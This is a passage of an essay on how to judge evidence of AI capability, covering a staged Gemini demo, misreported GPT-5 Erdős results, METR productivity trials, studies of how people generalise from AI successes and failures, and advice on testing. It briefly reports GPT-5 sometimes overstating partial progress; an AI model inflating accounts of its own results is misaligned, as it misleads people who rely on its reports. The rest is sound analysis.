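In the map scene, the prompt already contained the answer to "come up with a game idea". In another scene, Gemini recognises rock, paper, scissors from three pictures of a hand, but the prompt included the hint that it was a game. When given only the picture of the fist, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door.

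The number of attempts is unknown. Assembly, a manufacturing magazine, relays a Bloomberg report that Google had edited together successful responses. Chen admits that Gemini sometimes got the cup game wrong, including when two empty cups were swapped.

According to Chen, Gemini still correctly tracked a swap that was not among the worked examples in the real prompts, so it could apply a rule to new pictures. The BBC judged Gemini impressive but very similar in ability to GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time. A viewer who had seen the prompts could have reached the BBC's conclusion in December 2023 without being misled about live conversation.

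In March 2025, Google began releasing a feature that lets users talk live with Gemini about what their phone's camera sees. *5 ways to use Gemini Live with camera and screen sharing* (Sheth, 2025) announced it for all Gemini app users on two lines of phones that April, about 16 months after the video. The release doesn't show whether the product would win the cup game, but it does show that anyone who had decided real-time video conversation was a fantasy was wrong.

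A demonstration no longer supports a claim once viewers learn it was staged, so they are left with the evidence they had before watching it. They might reasonably lower their estimate of what the company had at the time a little, since a company with a working live version would probably have filmed that. The staging is almost no evidence about what the company will have two years later.

### Solutions that already existed

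In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open" on a website run by another mathematician, Thomas Bloom. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, passed on the news but described the problems as "previously unsolved". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had not known about. Weil deleted the post, and the news site The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted their mistake.

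The change from "listed as open" to "previously unsolved" made a successful literature search sound like a mathematical breakthrough. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney say they gave GPT-5 the page for each problem marked open on the site and told it to search the internet for a solution. They explain that "open" there roughly means that at least one professional mathematician had looked for a published solution without finding one. GPT-5 found solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten more. It also contributed one new idea that, along with suggestions from people on the site, helped settle an eleventh.

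As a literature search, the results were very good. One solution was a brief side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. Another was in a paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the problem and proves a more general result in different vocabulary. Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which GPT-5 falsely claimed to have found a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. The demonstration was strong evidence that GPT-5 could find existing solutions, but OpenAI's staff had presented it as evidence that GPT-5 could solve open problems.

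People kept mistaking solved problems for open ones, even when they were trying not to. According to Quanta Magazine, two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 to prove an answer to Erdős Problem 333. Barreto posted it as what they believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself before any human. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro had apparently solved, was a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A Google DeepMind team checked 700 problems marked open and resolved 13, but nine of them already had forgotten solutions.

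It is hard to prove that no solution exists somewhere in a century of journals. Bloom, Tao and others began to post failed searches on the website, recording when GPT-5 and similar models had found no published solution to a problem. These searches became one of the better ways to prevent the confusion that the models had caused. Sawhney and Sellke call a failed search a "soft certificate" that the published literature probably doesn't contain a solution.

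AI helped solve an open problem soon after the October episode, so anyone who had concluded from that episode that AI was a long way from doing so was wrong. On January 4, 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. The Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a top journal "without any hesitation". Quanta Magazine reports that on August 1 OpenAI announced ten more results from Astra, which it had not yet released, including solutions to three more Erdős problems.

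Checking results is a growing problem too. Price says he doesn't understand enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets, so he relies on Barreto to find mathematicians who can. Bloom reports seeing more and more papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI has written and checked but no human has read. Some of these papers may be right, but a reader who can't follow the proof has no good evidence that it's correct without a Lean check or an expert's opinion.

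### Reading failures with the same care

People select failures as well as successes, and a selected failure is weaker evidence than an unselected one. Suppose a critic gives the strong system from the earlier example 20 attempts and shares the worst. Although the system succeeds 90% of the time, it has an 88% chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts. The weak system will almost certainly fail at least once. A viewer who thought there was a 20% chance that the system was strong should therefore lower that estimate only to 18%. A single unselected failure would have lowered it to under 3%.

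A failure can also come from the prompt or the model version rather than a limit on what AI can do. A tester can tell these apart by changing one thing at a time.

If rewording a prompt fixes a failure while the model stays the same, the fault was in the prompt. When Barreto and Price told GPT-5.2 that nobody knew the answer to a problem, it made little progress. They began to get results after they learned to word the request so that the problem seemed easier than it was. A mathematician who had honestly described a problem as open, and saw GPT-5.2 fail, could have concluded that it couldn't do original mathematics.

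A developer who took part in METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, described below, saw the version of the model as the main issue. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* recalls that models released a few months into the trial could do far more with less guidance than the ones available in February. The developer could believe that AI had been a hindrance at first, but found this "much much harder to believe" a few months later, when doing similar work with newer models.

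Wouter van Doorn's opinion changed over a longer period. Van Doorn, who works for a customer-support company and nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics, took six months off in 2024 to do research. He thought then that he was still better at mathematics than AI. In August 2026 he told Quanta Magazine, "I don't hold a candle to current AI systems," though he still thinks his final proofs are simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's. His judgement in 2024 was probably right, and he sensibly treated it as temporary, taking the time off partly because he didn't know how good AI would be in a year or two.

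A failure is more likely to reflect a lack of capability if the strongest current model fails repeatedly, even when the request is reworded and the model has the tools a professional would use. Even a careful verdict needs a date, because it may soon be outdated. In October 2025, according to The Decoder, Tao saw the most immediate use of AI in mathematics as speeding up tedious work such as literature searches, rather than solving the hardest open problems. His view fitted the evidence he had, and the success rates recorded in January supported it. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture came about seven months after his remark.

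### Time saved, and time people think they saved

Using AI oneself removes the presenter but introduces other errors. The best-known evidence comes from a randomised trial at METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 16 open-source developers. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects were large, with about 1.1 million lines of code each.

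Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided for each one whether the developer could use AI. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When allowed AI, they mostly used a code editor called Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%, and after the trial they estimated a 20% cut. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a time saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

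The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is quite uncertain. The gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured is more useful today. The developers were experts in their own projects and had just spent months doing the tasks, but they were still wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower. The trial is out of date as a measure of what AI does for programmers. Becker and colleagues warned that it didn't show that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models wouldn't speed up the same developers.

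A second trial, which began in August 2025, suggests that newer models did save developers time. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, on more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

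METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for fear of being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The drop in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may also have put people off.

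Suppose AI cuts the time needed by 5% on each of 60 tasks and by 60% on each of another 40, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. The overall saving is 27%. If developers submit only the 60 tasks on which AI hardly helps, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. This selection is the opposite of that in a company's demonstration, because it leaves out the most impressive cases.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent thought AI tools made them three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable the tools made their work, respondents gave lower median answers, from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use the time they save to do things that would not have been worth doing before. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of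 a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was also far from random.

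### Easy tasks and a misleading kind of practice

Ordinary users make a similar error on very small tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants in total. The studies used GPT-4o, an older chatbot, and tasks that take less than five minutes without help, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you message.

One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another group did them, with or without AI by random assignment. The predictions for working without AI were close, averaging 99 seconds against an actual 94. With AI, the predicted time was 43 seconds and the actual time was 86. The predicted saving was therefore 55.7 seconds, but the actual saving was 7.5, too small to distinguish from chance. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than the predicted time for the entire task. On the easier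 versions of the tasks, using AI made people about 10 seconds slower.

A little practice did not correct this in another of the studies. Participants did two tasks either with AI or alone, then chose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that doing the task alone was faster, although on average it was. The researchers measured the effect immediately afterwards, so it may not last.

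These studies measure whether a person saves time by using AI, which is different from what AI can do. A chatbot can add 27 and 56 even if typing the question takes longer than doing the sum. Yu and colleagues discarded fewer answers as wrong or careless when participants used AI (2.3%) than when they worked alone (4.7%). Similarly, a system that slows down an expert programmer, who has to read and correct its suggestions, might still finish many tasks by itself. HLMI concerns machines that work unaided, so a claim like "it makes me three times as fast" is weak evidence about HLMI, even if true.

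### Judging the name instead of the model

Users' impressions also depend on what they have heard about a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six models, three GPT and three Claude. They first saw a web page presented as describing that model. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a stronger model from the same family for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest, so someone could be using GPT-3.5 while believing it was GPT-5.

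Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and make up funny acronyms. Before they started, those who expected a stronger model than the one they would use rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a weaker one. Using the model narrowed the gap between the two groups but didn't close it.

Each step up in the model people actually used, from weakest to strongest, raised the quality score of their work by 0.44 standard deviations, while the model's description had no clear effect. Yet the quality of their work didn't predict whether their opinion of the model rose or fell. Two other things did: whether the model had met their expectations and whether they felt more confident working with it.

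The results come from a single session with US crowdworkers. GPT-5 scored all the work, and human raters scored a sample of it. GPT-5's scores agreed only modestly with the raters' scores, but the raters agreed with each other no better. Scores this noisy could hide a weak link between quality and opinion. The result for the comparison with expectations is more convincing because it appeared on both scales that measured opinion.

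The study suggests that people can misjudge AI progress in either direction. Someone who expects a new model to be a genius may be disappointed even though it is much better than the last one, while someone who expects a toy may be amazed by something AI could already do two years earlier. Either person can mistake the gap between the model and their expectations for a change in what AI can do.

### Setting up a fair trial

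A translator who wants to know how well AI does their job could avoid most of these errors in an afternoon or two. Before trying any of the work with AI, they would pick ten pieces at random from last month and write down how many they expect the model to translate well enough to send to a client. Then they would run each piece once with the strongest model they can get and count every result. A colleague could remove the names and mix the AI's versions with human ones before anyone grades them. If speed matters too, they could time the work, since the METR trial shows how unreliable people's own sense of their speed can be.

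A trial of ten tasks can distinguish a very good system from a very bad one, but it is much less useful for comparing systems closer in ability. Suppose seven of the ten translations are good enough. This result is more than 6,000 times as likely from a system that succeeds 90% of the time as from one that succeeds 10% of the time, so it practically rules out the weak system. But it is only 1.7 times as likely from a system with an 80% success rate as from one with 50%, and the translator would need a much longer trial to tell those two apart. The result also covers only the kind of translation they do, so it doesn't by itself show how well the system would do other work.

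### Demonstrations that change nobody's mind

Even a fair demonstration may not move a sceptic. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has explained why, writing about demonstrations meant to convince people that future AI could threaten humanity. A knowledgeable sceptic who sees an AI system misbehave can study its code and training and reply that it was obviously going to do that. Some sceptics would have predicted the behaviour, while to others it only seems obvious afterwards. Either way, they weren't worried before and nothing has surprised them, so they see no reason to worry now.

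If someone expects an observation equally under both views, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it shouldn't change their beliefs about which is right. Byrnes adds that people doubt the danger for different reasons. He thinks some are wrong about how algorithms behave, and a demonstration may help them. Others trust people and institutions to respond sensibly, and an experiment on an algorithm doesn't test that.

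The same reasoning applies to dates for human-level AI. Someone may expect it around 2060 because they think robots will improve slowly. If they already expected AI to prove great theorems in the 2020s, they are right to keep their date when it does. Another such proof would give them no reason to change the date, but a robot that cleans an unfamiliar house might change their mind.

Several readers disagreed with Byrnes. One argued that the demonstrations that fail are weak. A person who laughs at the idea that a small piece of metal could hurt them from a distance will stop laughing when someone shoots an apple out of their hand. Byrnes accepted that this would work on some people, but said that a person who believes nobody would be stupid enough to switch on a dangerous AI would still believe it after any demonstration short of a real disaster.

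Another reader distinguished doubts about what AI will be able to do from doubts about whether it will be dangerous. This reader thought that many people who doubted AI's abilities had changed their minds after ChatGPT, but that no safe demonstration could settle whether humans would keep control. If so, Byrnes's argument is weaker when applied to when AI will match human capabilities than to the question he addressed, because a system can demonstrate a capability.

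A third objection was that accepting claims without demonstrations would reward anyone who raises an alarm, even a false one. Byrnes replied that Alan Turing and John von Neumann had good reasons to worry about advanced AI long before anyone could demonstrate it, and that people can check an indirect argument on its merits. The objector answered that most people can't check complicated arguments. Forecasts have this problem too, because a reader who can't assess the reasoning behind a date will tend to rely on what they have seen.

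One sceptic in the discussion named findings that would change their mind and others that wouldn't. This is a useful habit for anyone with a view on timelines. Suppose the person who expects HLMI around 2060 gives a 20% chance that it will arrive by 2035. They estimate in advance that the chance of a robot being able to clean unfamiliar houses without help by the end of 2028 is 50% if the early date is right and 10% if it isn't. If such a robot appears by then, the likelihood ratio is 5 and their estimate should rise to 56%. If none does, the ratio is 0.5/0.9 and their estimate should fall to about 12%.

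## Generalising from the tasks seen to the tasks not seen

Nobody can test an AI system on everything people do, so anyone with a view about human-level AI is generalising from a few tasks to many others. People do this with each other all the time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) gives everyday examples in an essay on mistaken predictions about AI. If a stranger in a foreign city gives sensible directions, a visitor may also ask them how to pay on the bus. If a shop assistant sends a customer to the garden tools for an electrical fitting, the customer will ask someone else where the bathroom fixtures are. Brooks calls this estimating competence from performance. It usually works with people, but he argues that it fails badly with machines.

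### Why it works for people

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) models this reasoning. In the model, a person's chance of succeeding at a task rises with their ability in the relevant area, such as mathematics, and falls with the task's difficulty. The model also assumes that succeeding at a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than succeeding at an easy one, and that failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Most modern standardised tests use models of this kind to estimate students' proficiency.

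In a made-up example, a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics.

| What the teacher sees | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Probability that the student is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a hard problem | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Solves an easy problem | 98% | 80% | 55% |
| Fails a hard problem | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Fails an easy problem | 2% | 20% | 9% |

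The teacher can now estimate the student's chances on problems the student hasn't tried. At the start, the student had a 35% chance of solving any given hard problem. That chance rises to 53% if the student solves one hard problem, or falls to 15% if the student instead fails one easy problem.

These predictions are right only if the student finds the same things difficult as other students do. People mostly do, because they have similar brains and learn arithmetic before calculus. An AI system learns differently, so different things may be difficult for it. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed a business school course in operations management but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". That combination would be very strange in a person, but it was unsurprising in a chatbot of that period, because such systems receive text in chunks of several letters rather than letter by letter.

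A test designed for one kind of test-taker can also mislead when given to another. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well for humans. The dog would score zero, partly because it can't read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence. With AI, an exam can instead overstate ability. A medical exam doesn't check whether candidates can keep track of a patient for six months, because the examiners can assume that nearly any adult who passes could learn to.

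### What people infer about AI

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people apply the human model to AI anyway. They gave ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average adult who took the test. But it failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for people, so how hard people found a problem didn't predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

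Another 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's performance, and 222 predicted that of a randomly chosen person. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find harder. Their predictions for ChatGPT fell with difficulty about half as steeply as the predictions for a person, but its actual performance hardly fell at all. Each participant then saw how ChatGPT had done on one problem and revised their prediction for another. Failures lowered their expectations more when the problem was easy, and successes raised them more when it was hard.

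Experience didn't fully correct the error. In a further experiment, 117 participants repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. Giving the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI would therefore produce an average success rate of 72%, compared with 66% for using the AI for everything. After 60 rounds, 34% of the participants who had worked with a chatty AI with a human name chose it for everything, compared with 15% of those who had worked with the same AI presented as a nameless "black box".

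Users can also reject a good system because its mistakes look stupid. Dewey is a chatbot that answers questions about parenting, mostly very well. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real wrong answers, all useless to the person asking. Some were errors a person might make, like answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install one. Others were stranger, like answering the same question with advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the more reasonable errors, 49% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones.

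People also seem to expect AI's abilities to be more uniform than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either an AI system or another person. The researchers had picked AI systems and people with similar accuracy on each topic, so there was no real reason to expect the two to differ.

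On average, participants who never saw the true scores thought the AI had beaten them by 3.0 points out of 12 and another person had beaten them by 0.8. Participants who saw the true scores after every set still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people after all 16 sets. They learned that the AI was better at some topics than others, but they continued to expect its scores on different topics to rise and fall together more than a person's would. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias.

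The AI systems in that experiment were question-answering models from before ChatGPT, and Dreyfuss and Raux tested a model from 2023 on their mathematics problems, so neither study shows what AI can do now. The findings about people may stay valid for longer, although years of using chatbots could have changed what people expect of AI.

### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same inference over a much wider range of subjects. They use the term "human generalization function" for how people estimate a model's chance of answering one question correctly from what they have seen it get right or wrong on others. To measure it, they asked people how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972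 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change people's beliefs about whether it could answer the other. For example, a correct answer about a television sitcom had no predicted effect on whether people thought the model could do arithmetic. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. Using a small language model trained on the survey, Vafa and colleagues estimated that a person would change their belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

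A more capable model can give worse results if users overestimate what it can do. Suppose two models both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users quickly find the first model's limits and ask it only about arithmetic, so all its answers are correct. They assume the second can do all mathematics, and if they ask it equally often about the three subjects, a third of its answers are wrong.

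To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared the predicted beliefs with the answers of eight models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest. Their score rises with confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and the weight on wrong answers depends on how harmful a mistake is. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight (0.569) for a user who would rely on any answer they thought more than 50% likely to be right, but lowest (0.379) for a user who required 99%.

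That reversal is much smaller than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, Alpaca, a far weaker model, came first with 0.392. A wrong answer has 99 times the weight of a right one at that threshold, so the score almost entirely measures how much people would doubt the wrong answers. For both models, people would have given those answers a roughly 60% chance of being right. The result is good evidence that people couldn't tell where either model would fail, but weak evidence that they were worse at it with the stronger one. The comparison also used a computer's predictions of what people would think, based on a survey about unnamed models.

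### When people cope with strange errors

A more recent experiment found less evidence of projection. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The researchers planted one, three or five errors, either in the simplest diagrams or in the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success.

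More errors led to lower bids, with averages of $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Participants bid $0.23 after seeing the tool fail on simple diagrams and $0.25 after seeing it fail on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Errors on simple diagrams did lower a separate survey measure of how useful participants expected AI to be, so there may be a small effect that didn't show up in the bids.

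Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept unhumanlike errors if the pattern is clear. They compare this to a calculator, which confuses nobody even though it is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation. In their experiment, the diagrams came in order of difficulty, all the errors were at one end, and participants saw a summary afterwards. In the mathematics experiment, ChatGPT's failures had no visible pattern. Someone trying out a new chatbot is usually in a situation closer to the mathematics experiment, because they see a handful of unrelated answers and have no list of failures.

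### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists noticed long ago that different tasks are difficult for machines and for people. In *The Universal Robot*, Hans Moravec describes how researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Reasoning programs already performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely.

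This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Moravec's explanation that human perception and movement are the product of a billion years of evolution, while deliberate reasoning is only "the thinnest veneer of human thought". Seeing and walking feel easy because the brain does the work unconsciously. If so, how easy a task feels to people is a poor guide to how easy it will be for a machine.

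Half a century later, part of the paradox no longer holds. In 2021 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed "carrying on a conversation" among the things people do without much thought that were hardest for machines. The Alexa Prize, a competition for conversational AI, once set the goal of talking coherently about popular topics for 20 minutes. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues remark in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) that this now seems almost trivial. AI has also become good at recognising speech and the contents of pictures, which are tasks of perception rather than reasoning.

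Skilled movement in ordinary surroundings is still hard for robots. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from July 2026, Brooks considered three tasks: helping an elderly person get out of bed, wash or use the toilet. He found no solid demonstration of a robot doing any of them, meaning one "that works again and again". He also knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could find its way around almost any American home, and he compared the homes in videos of humanoid robots to film sets with wide, clear walkways. Brooks has a reason to judge demonstrations strictly, because he was checking his own predictions, and he runs a robotics company that doesn't make humanoids. But he knows the problem well, because a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes.

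Moravec's paradox is still a good reason not to assume that an AI that can prove theorems can also do housework, but it no longer justifies assuming that AI will fail at everything a child finds easy.

### The first-step fallacy

In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objects to a different inference, from early success to eventual success. He credits the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Calling an achievement a first step towards AI assumes that a path leads from it to the goal, which is the point in doubt. Someone who climbs a hill gets closer to the sky but won't reach it by climbing. Dreyfus concluded that there was no reason to think researchers were making any progress towards AI.

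Mitchell describes four fallacies that she thinks produce overconfident predictions. The first is treating narrow and general intelligence as points on one continuum. Her examples of supposed first steps toward general intelligence include the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and the language model GPT-3, which one commentator called a step in that direction.

Of those examples, Deep Blue's skill at chess never developed into anything more general, but GPT-3's successors now solve research problems in physics and break into well-defended computer networks. Even someone who thinks human-level AI is decades away would find it hard to deny that GPT-3 led to more capable systems. Dreyfus was right that success on one task doesn't prove that a path exists, but his conclusion that there was no progress hasn't held up.

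Deep Blue's builders designed it for chess, and a new game would have required a new design. By contrast, it was clear fairly early that language models could attempt tasks nobody had specifically built them for, and that larger versions did better on many of them. When a method succeeds at new tasks without new engineering, that is evidence that the method is general. It doesn't show that the method will match every human capability, because some, such as learning on the job over months, might need something else.

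### Names, bodies and competence

Mitchell's other three fallacies concern Moravec's paradox, the belief that intelligence needs no body, and the words people use for AI. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 about programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so persuaded themselves that it understood something. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Mitchell applies his complaint to benchmarks. When models beat people on tests with names like "Reading Comprehension Dataset", headline writers announced that computers were better at reading. But the models could often score well by using statistical shortcuts in the questions, without having the skill the test was named after.

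This advice still applies. TasteVal and TASTE both have "taste" in their names, but they measure different skills and gave very different results. A reader can apply McDermott's test by replacing a benchmark's name with a description of what the model had to do.

The argument about bodies has held up less well, at least in its strong form. Mitchell cites research suggesting that human thought, including abstract thought, depends on the body and emotions, and she doubts that intelligence can be separated from them. Systems with no body have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A defender could reply that these systems learned from the writing of people who had bodies. Even if that explains their success, it means that a machine can do high-level reasoning without having a body itself.

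Brooks's warning about performance and competence has the most mixed record. In 2017 he pointed out that a program could correctly label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" but be unable to answer whether a person can eat a Frisbee. He also wrote that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student one month into a first course. Both gaps have since closed. A current chatbot can label the photograph and answer the question, and models now write and repair long programs.

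The warning was correct about the image labellers, which could only produce labels, but it was less helpful when more general systems arrived. According to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023), Brooks said about ChatGPT that people were again "completely misjudging some new AI demo", and that large language models might find a niche. Many people probably did overrate ChatGPT that winter. But Brooks's rule was itself a generalisation from the narrow systems he had seen over decades, and much of it did not apply to language models.

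### The jagged frontier

The "jagged frontier" is a metaphor for the unevenness of AI's abilities. On a map that places tasks farther from the centre the harder they are for people, the line around the tasks AI can do would extend far out in some directions and stay close to the centre in others. AI might therefore be able to do only one of two tasks that look equally hard to a person.

The term comes from a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which gave management consultants access to GPT-4. According to Dreyfuss and Raux's summary, the consultants' productivity fell overall when they misjudged whether a task was beyond the AI. They were highly trained and doing their own kind of work, but they couldn't reliably tell which tasks GPT-4 could do. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models can do many more tasks.

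Driverless taxis show how uneven AI's abilities can still be within one job. Waymo's cars carry passengers through several large American cities, but Brooks reports that remote staff sometimes have to tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and that the company pays gig workers to shut doors that passengers have left open. Closing a door is trivial for any taxi driver, but a car that can't do it can't finish the job without someone nearby to help.

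Whether the unevenness is shrinking depends on how one measures it. On a test with a maximum score, it has to shrink eventually as models improve. GPT-3.5 failed erratically on a fifth of the school mathematics problems, but a model that solves nearly all of them can fail on only a few. Many well-known failures from 2023 have disappeared in this way, and someone who uses the best models for ordinary desk work will probably find fewer baffling mistakes than they did then.

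On a scale with no maximum, the gap between AI's best and worst abilities probably widened during 2026, even if both improved. In January, leading models were solving one or two per cent of the open Erdős problems they tried. By late November, a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Brooks, writing in July, saw no visible progress towards robots that can care for the elderly.

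People who disagree about whether the frontier is becoming smoother or more jagged may be looking at different parts of it. A forecast of HLMI depends on the areas where AI is improving most slowly, while a forecast of SAR depends only on AI's ability to do AI research.

### Scores that rise together

There is a good case for generalising more than the older arguments allow, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. GPT-6 Astra came first among the five agents that Chandra and colleagues tested in physics, and it also broke into AISI's simulated network. Claude Opus 5.5 came second in physics and beat the human experts at choosing AI experiments. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which would make little sense if the scores were uncorrelated.

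Developers train one general model on a huge range of material, so more computing power and better training methods improve many abilities at once. This makes it reasonable to start by expecting an AI that is good at some tasks to be good at others, even though the people in Kelly and colleagues' experiment were wrong about the particular systems they saw.

A made-up example with three generations of a model shows how easy it is to confuse what the correlation supports with what it doesn't. Each score is the percentage of tasks the model did as well as a professional would.

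| Model | Mathematics | Office tasks | Running a shop for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| Middle | 60% | 45% | 10% |
| Newest | 95% | 70% | 20% |

The scores in the three columns rise together almost perfectly, so a fourth model that does better at mathematics will probably be better at running a shop too. But the newest model matches professionals on nearly all the mathematics and fails at the shop four times out of five. Scores can be strongly correlated even when models' abilities are very uneven by human standards, because the correlation compares models with one another, not with people.

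Benchmarks also cover a limited part of human work. Most use tasks that a computer can present and score, and that end within hours. Scores on such tasks could rise together for years without showing much about how well AI could do nursing, or carry out a project whose success only becomes clear after several months.

### When to generalise and when to test

A sensible rule is to generalise only when the new task resembles the old ones in what makes tasks hard for AI. How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to this. On the evidence from 2026, four features matter most: whether the work happens entirely on a computer, how long it takes, whether the goal is well defined, and whether someone or something can check the answer. Generalising is reasonable if the new task matches on all four and the system has already succeeded on a varied set of similar tasks. If any of the four differs,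 the system should be tested directly on the new task.

Burden suggests reporting the largest maze a system solves reliably. The share of mazes it solves is less useful because it depends on which mazes the tester happened to pick. Testers can find a similar limit for other tasks by making the task longer, or the instructions vaguer, until the system starts to fail. That limit applies beyond the examples tried.

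A structural engineer who reads that GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 research calculations in physics might wonder how much of their own job it could do.

- Calculating the load on a beam from given figures is short, well defined and checkable, and resembles the physics problems. The engineer can reasonably expect the system to be good at it.
- Reviewing 200 pages of drawings for conflicts also happens on a computer, but it is much longer and depends on reading images. The engineer should test it on a few old projects where the conflicts are already known.
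- Persuading a client to drop an unsafe design has no checkable answer, so the physics result is almost no evidence either way.
- Inspecting a cracked wall behind a boiler requires a body, and the physics result is no evidence about robots.

The beam calculation passes the rule, but that doesn't settle whether to use the system without supervision. Suppose each correct calculation saves $200 and each undetected mistake costs $19,800. Unchecked use then saves money only if the system is right more than 99% of the time (19,800 divided by 20,000). A record of 49 out of 50 is 98%, and with so few problems the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 99.9%. To be reasonably confident of a rate above 99%, the engineer would need about 300 calculations in a row without an error, so it is cheaper to check each result.

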